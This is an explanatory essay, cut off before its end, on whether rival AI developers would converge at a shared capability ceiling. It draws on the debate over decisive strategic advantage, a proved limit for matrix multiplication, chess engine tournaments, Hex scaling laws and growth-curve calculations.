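# Would rival AI systems converge at a shared capability ceiling, and would leads then stop mattering?

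## What is the argument that rival AI systems will converge?

The argument for convergence is that if AI capability has an upper limit, a developer who reaches it early cannot improve any further. The others eventually catch up, and all of them have systems of about the same strength. Chess programs are a familiar precedent, since the best ones mostly draw with one another from a balanced start. The argument is a reason to doubt the assumption, common in writing about AI competition, that whoever builds the most capable systems first will stay ahead, perhaps permanently.

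A good deal of policy depends on whether the argument is sound. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale says much AI policy thinking assumes that an actor with a sufficiently superior AI could disempower every opponent. If rivals converge, that assumption is weaker, and so is much of the case for hurrying.

### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument is this:

1. There is a capability ceiling, a level of performance that no system can exceed, either on one task or in general.
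2. Several developers can reach the ceiling or come close to it.
3. Systems at or near the ceiling are roughly equal.
4. Roughly equal systems cannot defeat one another.
5. Therefore early leads do not last, and a developer gains little by racing for one.

Premises 1 to 3 are empirical, so the relevant evidence comes from measurements of AI systems and from mathematics and physics. Premise 4 is strategic, because it depends on what the systems' owners can do to each other, and on the weapons, resources and warning they have. The conclusion is partly empirical and partly strategic. Even if every lead eventually shrinks to nothing, racing could still be worthwhile if a lead is valuable enough while it lasts.

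Premise 3 is almost trivially true for two systems exactly at the ceiling, but harder to assess for systems that are only near it. A system that completes 99% of its tasks and one that completes 99.99% are less than one percentage point apart, yet the weaker one fails a hundred times as often. Whether that counts as rough equality depends on how serious a single failure is.

Premise 2, that several developers can reach the ceiling, also depends on the unstated assumption that the leader does not stop the others on the way.

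### What a lead could win

A lead big enough to stop everyone else is usually called a decisive strategic advantage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a level of technological and other advantages that would let its holder "achieve complete world domination". A lead can be large, and very useful in a negotiation or a war, without being decisive. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to get the governments it wanted there.

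Pimpale proposes a definition that is easier to apply. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it has both the ability and the plausible political will to halt everyone else's development of stronger technology while continuing its own. Under this definition, a decisive strategic advantage is exactly the power to make premise 2 false. A capability ceiling does not protect a developer if a rival shuts down that developer's data centres before it reaches the ceiling.

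The result would be a unipolar outcome, in which one actor holds dominant power. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes the extreme case, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. In a multipolar outcome, several actors hold comparable power. Both terms describe who controls what, which depends only partly on capability. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for a reading group on Bostrom's book, observes that an AI program could outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might each control their own copies of it.

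### Lag and gap

People describe the distance between two developers as a time lag or a capability gap, which are easy to confuse. The time lag is how long after the leader the follower reaches a given level of capability. The capability gap is the difference in their performance at one moment. The lag can stay fixed while the gap shrinks or grows.

Suppose a follower is always exactly one year behind the leader. In one scenario, capability has a ceiling of 100 points, and the leader covers half of the remaining distance each year. In another, there is no ceiling, and the leader's capability doubles each year.

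| Year | Ceiling: leader | Ceiling: follower | Ceiling: gap | No ceiling: leader | No ceiling: follower | No ceiling: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 75 | 50 | 25 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5 | 75 | 12.5 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 93.75 | 87.5 | 6.25 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | 96.9 | 93.75 | 3.1 | 32 | 16 | 16 |

The follower is no faster in one world than in the other. Under the ceiling its disadvantage almost disappears, and without the ceiling the disadvantage doubles every year. (As a ratio, the gap without a ceiling is constant, since the follower always has half the leader's capability. Which measure matters depends on what the capability is for.)

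A short lag between rivals also doesn't mean that a ceiling is near. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a long-standing conjecture about which algebraic calculations are hard, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's result was stronger. Both companies showed that a certain calculation on an n-by-n table of numbers needs a number of steps that grows faster than any fixed power of n, but Anthropic proved a higher minimum. The best known method takes about 2ⁿ steps, far above both minimums, which left plenty of room for a stronger result even though the two companies were nearly level.

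### Four kinds of ceiling

The word "ceiling" covers limits of very different strength. Some follow from mathematical theorems or from physics, some from a shortage of money, data or time, and some exist only in the test used to measure capability.

The clearest example of a proved ceiling comes from multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 further work had lowered the power to about 2.371, as Maier (2026) recounts in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The lowest power that any method can achieve is called the exponent of matrix multiplication. It cannot be below 2, because the answer has n² entries to write down. On October 2, 2026, OpenAI released a method that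 reaches 9/4, or 2.25, and on November 24 it proved that no method can do better.

For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, the schoolbook method takes a trillion operations. The 2024 record method takes about three billion, and the new record takes one billion. An exponent of 2 would reduce this to a hundred million, but no AI system, however capable, will ever reach that exponent.

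As of October, three outside mathematicians, Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam, had shown only that 9/4 was the best that OpenAI's particular kind of argument could give, so a rival with another idea might still have gone lower. The November proof rules out every approach. It begins by supposing that some algorithm, of whatever design, beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. One could then use that algorithm to repeatedly shrink a type of computing network that checks whether all the words in a list are different. But those networks have a provable minimum size, and the repeated shrinking would take them below it, so no such algorithm exists. OpenAI also wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. Go Check Yourself (2026) rebuilt it and passed it through two separate checking programs, as described in *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness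 circuit bridge*.

Experts in this case had also put the ceiling in the wrong place. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent was 2. He was more shocked that anyone could prove a limit above 2 than by the number itself. Guesses about where AI capability in general will top out rest on much less evidence than those colleagues had.

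The episode also shows the difference between convergence caused by a ceiling and catching up by imitation, which look alike from outside. Other researchers matched OpenAI's October result within weeks. Rafael Pass gave an independent proof, and on October 27 the complexity theorist Amir Shpilka (2026) wrote out a concrete procedure in *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. They caught up because OpenAI had published, not because of the ceiling. The ceiling makes the tie permanent, since OpenAI can never again move ahead of them on this measure.

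A company can still lead on other measures, such as speed. The theorem limits how fast the number of operations grows as the tables get larger, but not how fast chips perform each operation. Two companies can therefore reach the same proved ceiling while one finishes the job in half the time. Maier expects no change to practical computing.

Physical limits apply equally to every developer. No signal can travel faster than light, and erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. But many of these limits are limits on efficiency. A developer with twice the energy supply can do twice the computing at the same efficiency, so developers could reach the same physical ceiling and still do very unequal amounts of computing.

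Developers usually run into practical ceilings, such as limits on money, data and time, long before they reach physical ones. Mateusz considers that AI research might stall or plateau, or that disappointed investors might bring on another "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest dry up. Followers could narrow the gap while that lasted. But practical ceilings can change, and they are higher for richer developers. The leader may also be the first to raise its own. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports the view that AI could relieve a shortage of computing power by speeding up the design and production of better chips.

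Scores can converge because a test has a ceiling, even while the systems taking it grow further apart. A benchmark scored in percent stops at 100. Suppose the numbers in the table above for the world without a ceiling are the length, in hours, of the longest task each system can complete, and the longest task on some test takes eight hours. Both developers' systems would score 100% from year 4 on, although the leader would be eight hours ahead that year and sixteen hours ahead the next.

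None of these ceilings directly establishes that rivals will converge. Proved ceilings are permanent and shared, but each covers a narrow task, and nobody has proved one for capability in general. Practical ceilings apply to far more tasks, but they may not be shared or permanent. The convergence argument requires a ceiling on the abilities that decide contests between developers, such as finding flaws in an opponent's software or designing weapons. That ceiling must also be low enough for rivals to reach it before the leader has already won.

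### Who expects one winner, and who does not

Bostrom's case for a single winner depends on how far ahead the leading project is at the critical moment. In Grace's summary, leading projects in past technologies were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next. Whether such a lead is decisive depends on the speed of the "takeoff", the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence (AI far beyond the best human minds). If progress accelerates during the takeoff, a project that started just behind the leader may be far behind when the leader reaches superintelligence. This is the pattern in the right-hand half of the table, with steeper growth.

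Amadori and colleagues use "dominance doctrine" for the expectation that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will overpower all others. Its proponents expect AI to take over AI research, after which any gap would only widen. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) compares this advantage to the one the United States had during the few years when only it had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union did catch up, however, and the United States did not use its monopoly to prevent it. Alexander argues that the incentive to do so was strong, and would be stronger if superintelligence allowed a bloodless victory.

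Few of the arguments for a multipolar outcome involve a ceiling. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's page, argues that new technologies usually spread because their inventors earn more by selling them than by hoarding them. He adds that a small group that keeps its invention to itself goes on to do research more slowly than the rest of the world. Christiano estimated in 2014 that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a developer spending a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, which is still large but much less implausible. Pimpale argues that because present-day systems need long training runs, a takeoff would last months or years, and several projects would probably be going through it together.

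With a capability ceiling, followers could close the gap even without leaks or purchases. If each round of self-improvement yields less than the one before, the leader's growth levels off, and a follower that stays a fixed time behind draws closer in capability. But a ceiling does not rule out Bostrom's scenario. Growth can be explosive before it levels off, in which case the gap widens before it closes. Someone who expects convergence and someone who expects a single winner could therefore agree on the whole growth curve and disagree only about whether the leader can do anything decisive while the gap is widest.

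That disagreement matters to the case for racing, which Mateusz breaks into four claims: that AI could in principle give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have one, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost, and that trying is still its best option once rivals react. Convergence would mainly undermine the third claim. Mateusz warns that if that claim is false and the race goes ahead anyway, both sides may end up in something like the Cold War nuclear stand-off, with neither able to win and a high risk of a destructive exchange.

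## What happened to game-playing programs as they neared perfect play?

From the normal starting position, the best chess programs now draw with one another almost every time. Yet one of them, Stockfish, has won the leading tournament for chess programs twelve seasons in a row, because the organisers start games from lopsided positions. Chess programs therefore seem to support or contradict the premise that systems near a ceiling are roughly equal, depending on where their games begin. Simpler games allow a stricter test, since researchers know what perfect play is in some of them and can measure how far a program falls short.

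### How ratings measure strength

Chess organisations usually express strength as an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Only the difference between two ratings matters. A win counts as 1 point and a draw as half a point. If one player's rating is d points higher than the opponent's, that player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With a rating difference of 100 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64, so that player should collect about 64 points from 100 games. A difference of 400 points gives an expected score of 0.91.

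The formula comes from an older statistical model, the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each player a positive number for strength. A player of strength A should take a share A/(A + B) of the points against a player of strength B. An Elo rating is this strength on a logarithmic scale, so 400 extra points mean ten times the strength (Neumann and Gros, 2022, *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*).

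An expected score doesn't distinguish between wins and draws. Over 100 games, a player could score 64 points with 64 wins and 36 losses, or with 28 wins and 72 draws. Two wins and 98 draws give a score of only 51, which corresponds to a rating lead of 7 points. When nearly every game is a draw, ratings are close together even if one player never loses.

### Why two strong players draw

Under perfect play, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. A player's move cannot improve that result for the player, but a bad move can make it worse. Most experts believe that the starting position is a draw, although nobody has proved it. If they are right, a player loses only by making an error large enough to turn a draw into a loss, and many errors are too small to do that. For example, when only the two kings and one knight remain, the player with the knight is a whole piece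 ahead but cannot force checkmate.

White's advantage from moving first is also too small to win by itself. Chess programs give each position a number, positive if White is better, and one unit traditionally meant roughly the value of a pawn. Traditional programs put the starting position at about +0.15 to +0.20, according to the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the tournament that Stockfish keeps winning. In version 15.1, Stockfish's developers redefined its scale so that +1 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. The new scale gives somewhat lower numbers, so White starts with well under a 50% chance of winning.

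*Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues, 2020) provides evidence that chess is a draw with perfect play. AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learns a game by playing against itself, played 10,000 games against itself at one second per move and 1,000 at one minute per move. With more time, it drew more often, and White's average score fell from 51.8% to 50.8%. If White could force a win, its score should eventually rise as play improves. But AlphaZero does not play perfectly even with a minute per move, so there may be a forced win that it did not find.

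The draws depend little on stalemate, the rule that a game is drawn when the player to move has no legal move and their king is not under attack. *Reimagining Chess with AlphaZero* reports only 0.8% fewer draws at one minute per move when stalemate counted as a win.

A simplified model shows how this margin for error affects ratings. Suppose a program loses only if it makes a serious error and its opponent doesn't, and the stronger of two programs always makes half as many serious errors as the weaker one.

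| Weaker program errs in | Stronger program errs in | Draws | Stronger program's score | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of games | 20% of games | 56% | 60% | 70 |
| 10% of games | 5% of games | 86% | 52.5% | 17 |
| 1% of games | 0.5% of games | 98.5% | 50.25% | 2 |

The stronger program is twice as reliable in every row, but its rating lead almost disappears. Real games are more complicated because one error can make another more likely. Still, the draw rate in the last row is close to that of today's best correspondence players.

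### Results from balanced positions

In correspondence chess, players have days or weeks for each move and may use chess programs to analyse their games. The main organising body, the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF), asked the statistician Mark Glickman in 2021 to replace its Elo-based ratings. His paper *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities* (2025) reports that about 95% of games between the ICCF's top players were draws, while weaker players drew far less often.

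To check whether strength itself made draws more likely, Glickman examined 149,731 games from 2016 to 2022 between players rated exactly 50 points apart. Draws became more likely as the players' average rating rose, though the increase slowed slightly at the top, where draws were already close to inevitable. Top players' ratings had stagnated under the old rating system because a long series of draws between similarly rated players hardly changes their ratings. In 2023, the ICCF adopted Glickman's new system, in which the chance of a draw rises with the players' strength.

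In the latest completed world championship final, no game was won on the board. The final ran from November 2022 to August 2025, with 17 players and 136 games. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and 10 wins, and all ten wins came because one player, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died during the event. The ten players who received those wins drew all their other games and now share the title. The next final started in December 2024 with only 15 players because the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to enter.

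Other correspondence tournaments show much the same pattern as that final. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that around 98% of games are drawn in many of them. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster, organised a tournament that began in November 2025 to test a new scoring system. To separate the players, the system gives more points for some draws than for others, depending on who has more material at the end.

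Programs playing without people behave similarly. Noomen (2021), in *TCEC 21 superfinal opening PGN available*, describes two matches between Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. In the first match, all 100 games began from the normal starting position and ended in draws. The second used a selection of more or less balanced openings and produced 96 draws and two wins for each side.

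Two years earlier, the same two programs still won some games against each other from the starting position. *Leela-Stockfish "no opening book" match results* (jimgl..., 2019) lists 40 games with Leela as White, of which it won seven, lost two and drew 31. The programs were weaker then, but they were also playing at a fast pace, so their later improvement may not explain the whole change.

### What happens when the openings are unbalanced

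TCEC holds leagues for chess programs, and the best two of each season meet in a 100-game match, the superfinal. The organisers choose the first few moves of each game because many programs would otherwise repeat the same openings, and TCEC expects close to 90% draws when strong, well-matched programs play long games from unbiased positions. It also worries that the wrong program could win. If 95 of the 100 games are draws and one program wins the other five 3 to 2, the result may be pure luck, since five decisive games between two identical programs would also always produce a winner.

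The organisers therefore pick openings that already favour one side. To keep this fair, each program plays each opening twice, once from the better side and once from the worse. If both programs win from the better side, they remain level. A program gets ahead by winning from the better side and drawing from the worse, or by winning both games.

The bias has to be large to have any effect. Jeroen Noomen, who chooses the superfinal openings, found that a position was almost certain to end in a draw if Leela rated it below about +0.30. Most of the positions chosen for season 28, in 2025, had ratings between 0.90 and 1.10. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) describes this range as the edge between a win and a draw. In such positions, an error too small to matter in a normal game can change the result.

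In the superfinals that Stockfish won from 2016 to 2019, 62% to 81% of the games were draws. The share has since fallen to about half and then lower, according to results published by the chess news site Chessdom. The last column below gives the rating gap calculated from each score with the Elo formula.

| Season | Year | Opponent | Stockfish's wins | Draws | Stockfish's losses | Score | Rating gap |
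|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 | 52–48 | 14 |
| 26 | 2024 | Leela | 31 | 52 | 17 | 57–43 | 49 |
| 27 | 2024–25 | Leela | 35 | 47 | 18 | 58.5–41.5 | 60 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 | 57.5–42.5 | 53 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 | 59–41 | 63 |

The organisers control the draw rate through the openings, so its fall does not mean that the programs are becoming less equal. In season 27, the programs had almost no freedom to choose their own opening, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025). The table also does not prove that Stockfish's lead is growing, since the openings change every season and luck alone can move a 100-game score by several points. But the lead has clearly not vanished, as Stockfish won season 29 for its twelfth title in a row and its nineteenth overall.

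Season 20 came close to being an experiment on this point, because Noomen had arranged the openings from least to most unbalanced. After 70 games, Stockfish and Leela had five wins each. Stockfish then won the last 30 games by nine wins to three, as the grandmaster Matthew Sadler recounts in *The TCEC20 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Draws fell from 86% of the first 70 games to 60% of the last 30. According to Sadler, Stockfish pulled ahead because it was better both at winning from good positions and at surviving bad ones. The sample is small, and if each of the 12 decisive games were a coin toss, Stockfish would win at least nine about 7% of the time. But Sadler notes that Stockfish had also pulled away in season 19.

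The rating gap between two programs depends partly on how they are tested. Kaufman (2021), a developer of chess programs, warns in *Unbalanced Human Openings V2.00 released* that a new top program will get a much higher rating if testers use unbalanced openings for many of its games. He was worried about rating lists that mixed balanced and unbalanced openings. Stockfish's developers use unbalanced openings because frequent draws make it hard to tell whether a change improves the program. Pohl, in *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, expected the switch to cut draws in their tests from around 90% to around 50%.

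Stockfish is still improving on tests of this kind. Its developers report gains over the previous version of up to 46 Elo points for Stockfish 17, 46 for Stockfish 18 and 44 for Stockfish 19. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses against Stockfish 18. Engines evidently have more room to improve when games start from unbalanced positions than from balanced ones, where they are already close to the ceiling.

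### Reckless and the causes of catching up

Rivals can get close to a champion even during a long run of titles. Reckless, a program by Arseniy Surkov and two co-authors, first applied to TCEC in August 2024. It finished 22nd in a tournament in spring 2025 and eighth in the next one that winter. In early 2026 it came second in the top division, with 34 points to Stockfish's 35, and reached the superfinal ahead of Leela, according to Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up*. Other programs have moved up too. After season 28, Chessdom counted at least six that could compete for a place in the next superfinal, whereas three had dominated before.

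A ceiling is an unlikely cause of this convergence, because Stockfish was still gaining strength while the others closed in. Shared knowledge is a more likely cause. Stockfish's code is open, so newcomers can study its methods instead of rediscovering them. Stockfish's developers have also drawn on a rival's work, training Stockfish 19 with hundreds of billions of positions that a strong Leela network had evaluated. This resembles distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, except that Stockfish is the stronger engine overall and usually beats Leela.

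The superfinal also shows how much a small difference can be worth. In the top division, Stockfish beat Reckless by only 4.5 to 3.5 over eight games. Over 100 games from unbalanced openings, it won by 18 points. A rating gap of about 60 points is modest, since the weaker program still takes two points in every five, but over a long match it nearly always decides who wins. (Whether rivalry between AI developers is more like the balanced games or the unbalanced ones is a separate question.)

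### Hex, Connect Four and checkers

Nobody has a perfect chess player to compare Stockfish with, but perfect players exist for the board game Hex on small boards. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their own two sides wins. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex to study how playing strength grows with computing power, and what happens when it can grow no further.

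Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 models, ranging from a single artificial neuron to eight layers of 1,024, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved about 2,800 copies of the models at various points during training. Each pair of copies for the same board size played 1,024 games, and the results gave every copy an Elo rating. To fix the top of the scale, Jones also matched the best models against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, and set MoHex's rating at zero.

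On every board, the best rating achievable with a given amount of computing followed the same S-shaped curve. With very little computing, the models played no better than chance. Past a threshold, each tenfold increase in computing added about 500 Elo points. The curve then flattened at a rating of zero, where the models played as well as MoHex and more computing did not raise the rating.

Jones reports that, on the slope, a model with twice its opponent's computing wins about two games in three. (The 500-point figure gives a slightly higher number, because doubling adds 150 points, for an expected score of 70%.) Jones notes that a very simple game would give the same odds. Each player draws one random number per unit of computing, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws wins two times out of three. A trained model may similarly have a stock of strategies in proportion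 to its computing, with the better strategy winning, but Jones says the matching odds could be a coincidence.

The ceiling is higher on larger boards. Adding one row and one column multiplies the computing needed for perfect play by seven. On a 9×9 board, one graphics card needed a little under three hours. If the pattern continued, a 14×14 board would take the same card more than five years.

A fixed advantage in computing can therefore be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on the difficulty of the task. Suppose one developer always has seven times as much computing as another. On a board small enough for both to play perfectly, they are evenly matched. On a board so large that more computing would still improve both developers' play, the sevenfold advantage is worth about 420 Elo points, and the developer with more computing scores around 92% against the other.

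Programs can also make up for less training by doing more computing during the game. Jones found that a model with ten times the training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the computing during play. A follower with a less trained model can therefore match the leader if it has enough computing power to do the extra computing in every game.

Neumann and Gros found similar curves in Connect Four and Pentago, games in which players try to get four or five tokens in a row. They again trained AlphaZero models of many sizes, and ratings rose steadily with the logarithm of computing until play was close to perfect. They confirmed that near-perfect play caused the plateau in Connect Four by testing the models against a solver, a program that always finds the best move. The largest models came within 10 Elo points of the solver, equivalent to an expected score of about 49% against it.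 For Pentago, they had only a near-perfect opponent to test against.

Neumann and Gros found that playing strength grew with computing to the power 0.55 in both games, so a program with twice its opponent's computing has an expected score of about 59%. They estimate the power for Hex at about 1.3 and do not know why it differs, though the games themselves or the design of the networks may be the cause. The same lead in computing therefore gives different amounts of advantage in different tasks, even before any ceiling limits performance.

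Checkers has a proven ceiling. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta showed that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. Their computers worked backwards from every ending with ten or fewer pieces, and forwards from the start, until the two searches met. No opponent, however intelligent, can beat the resulting strategy.

Perfect play does not always lead to a draw. The first player can force a win in Connect Four and in Hex, which has no draws. Two perfect players of either game are equal only in that each wins when it moves first, so Jones had every pair of models take turns going first.

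### What a plateau in ratings means

Researchers could check the Hex and Connect Four programs against a perfect opponent, which showed that the plateaus came from perfect or nearly perfect play. The evidence for chess is less direct. A hundred draws in a row show that neither program could beat the other, but that would happen even if both had the same weaknesses. They might also draw this often if White had a forced win too long and obscure for any current program to find.

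Programmers have built tables that give the result of perfect play for every chess position with seven or fewer pieces, and 34% of the games in the season 27 superfinal ended when they reached a position in these tables. There are far too many positions with more pieces to list this way.

Stockfish makes mistakes in unusual positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)*, an essay on an online forum, presents a type of position called a fortress, in which White has extra pieces but can't break through because Black can move the king back and forth behind a closed wall. A beginner can see that it's a draw, but Stockfish rates it as winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the rules declare a draw. According to the essay, Leela does no better.

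This error of judgement puts Stockfish in no danger of losing from the stronger side of a fortress, but it could still lose half a point by giving up a real advantage to reach a position that only looked winning. According to a reply to the essay, the weakness has survived because Stockfish's developers accept a change only if it passes a test in which the program plays games against itself. Fortresses are rare in such games, so code for recognising them has not added enough strength to justify the extra complexity. Ratings from ordinary games are therefore a poor guide to how a program would handle positions that seldom arise in them.

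The essay also points out that a player doesn't need to be perfect to dominate. It puts Stockfish's rating at about 3700 and the highest human rating ever at 2882. Taken at face value, that gap gives Stockfish an expected score of 99%, even allowing for draws by fortress.

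## When does a ceiling make a lead shrink?

A ceiling shrinks a lead only once the leader is so close to it that each month of work adds less than the month before. Until then, the lead can widen for years, even if both developers eventually reach the ceiling. In the board game Hex, researchers could see performance level off because they could test their systems against a perfect opponent. No such opponent exists for AI in general, so the case for convergence depends on assumptions about how capability grows and on what is measured.

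### The same lag under three growth laws

Suppose a follower always has the capability that the leader had four months earlier. If capability grows exponentially, the ratio between the two never changes. For example, if capability doubles every year, the leader is always 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, times as capable as the follower.

The length of task that AI systems can complete has grown roughly exponentially. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures this length as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that a system has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the current doubling time at about 3.6 months. At that pace, a system with a four-month lead can complete tasks about 2.2 times as long as its rival can.

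Growth can also accelerate towards some date T, as when capability equals 1/(T − t) at time t. This formula reaches infinity at T, so real growth would have to depart from it before then. A year before T, the leader is at 1 and a follower four months behind is at 0.75, a ratio of 1.33. A month before T, the leader is at 12 and the follower is at 2.4, a ratio of 5. The ratio at time t is always 1 + lag/(T − t).

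If growth follows an S-curve, capability levels off at a ceiling. One such curve is 1/(1 + e^(−2t)), where t is in years from the midpoint and the ceiling is 1. On this curve, the capability gap between the leader and a rival four months behind is about 0.16 when the leader is at the midpoint and about 0.016 two years later.

| Growth law | Moment | Leader | Follower | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
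| Doubling every year | Start | 1 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 1.26 |
| Doubling every year | 3 years later | 8 | 6.35 | 1.65 | 1.26 |
| Accelerating | 1 year before T | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.33 |
| Accelerating | 1 month before T | 12 | 2.4 | 9.6 | 5 |
| S-curve | 2 years before midpoint | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.93 |
| S-curve | Midpoint | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 1.47 |
| S-curve | 2 years after midpoint | 0.982 | 0.966 | 0.016 | 1.02 |

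The early part of an S-curve is almost exactly exponential. While two developers are both on that part, the ratio of their capabilities stays steady and the gap between them grows, so an observer could not tell from either that a ceiling lay ahead.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the accelerating law to national economies. In its simplest model, without trade or copying, every country follows the same curve from a different starting point. A smaller country therefore stays a fixed number of years behind, yet the leader ends up with more than 99% of world output. The essay expresses doubt that this would happen by default, mainly because countries that are behind can copy technology.

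There is some evidence that AI progress is speeding up. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not surprise METR. Outsiders cannot easily check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A single doubling of speed would also fit exponential growth at a faster rate, since the accelerating law requires the speed to keep rising.

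A shortage of computing power could prevent that. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would bring only limited gains until the developer acquired more chips.

### The "meek models" calculation

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) derives convergence from the diminishing returns observed in training language models. It compares a leader that spends more on training every year with a developer that never spends more than $1,000 on a model. It calls the cheap model "meek".

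Their measure is loss, which describes how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, so the ceiling on performance is a floor on loss. The paper uses this law:

L = 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

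C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The 1.7 is the loss that would remain no matter how large C became, because text is partly unpredictable. Returns diminish steeply, since halving the rest of the loss takes almost 90 times as much compute (2^(1/0.155)).

Three growth factors determine how C changes each year:

- Better hardware gives 1.4 times as many operations per dollar.
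- Better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times as much.
- The leader spends 3.57 times as many dollars. The paper gets this figure by dividing the fivefold yearly growth in training compute between 2010 and 2022 by the hardware factor.

Both developers benefit from hardware and algorithms, so the follower's effective compute grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 times a year. The leader's grows by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14 times. If both start with C₀ operations, the 1.7 cancels out and the gap in loss after t years is

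gap = 1070 × C₀^(−0.155) × [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)].

The paper assumes that $1,000 buys about 10^20 operations, which makes the part before the bracket 0.85. The formula then simplifies to

gap = 0.85 × (0.809^t − 0.664^t).

At the start both powers equal 1, so there is no gap. A gap opens because the leader's term falls faster. After some years the leader has almost no removable loss left, so the gap is roughly the follower's remaining removable loss, which falls by 19% a year.

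To find when the gap is widest, one sets its rate of change to zero. Writing α for the exponent 0.155, and g_h, g_a and g_i for the growth factors of hardware, algorithms and investment, the answer is

t = ln[ln(g_h g_a g_i) / ln(g_h g_a)] / (α ln g_i).

With the paper's numbers this is ln(1.93)/0.197, or about 3.3 years.

| Years | Leader's budget | Follower's budget | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
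| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The last budget is about the size of the world's annual output, so spending cannot grow at this rate for 20 years. Slower growth in spending would only make the leader's advantage smaller. In the paper's variations, the gap changes little even if investment stops growing after five years.

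The starting budget affects the size of the gap but not when it peaks. The exponent matters much more. With an exponent of 0.057, from an earlier estimate of the loss law, the formula gives a peak after about nine years (the paper gives about ten).

The follower keeps falling further behind in time. At these growth rates, it takes 1.93 times as long as the leader to reach any given loss, so it needs more than 19 years to match the loss the leader reached after 10. The gap in loss still shrinks, because the leader's extra years of progress reduce loss by less and less.

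Leading AI companies are more evenly matched than this, since all of them keep raising their spending. If two companies' effective compute grows 14-fold a year and one is four months behind, the leader always has about 2.4 times as much as the other. Under the same loss law, the gap in loss between them shrinks by about a third every year from the start.

### What a small difference in loss is worth

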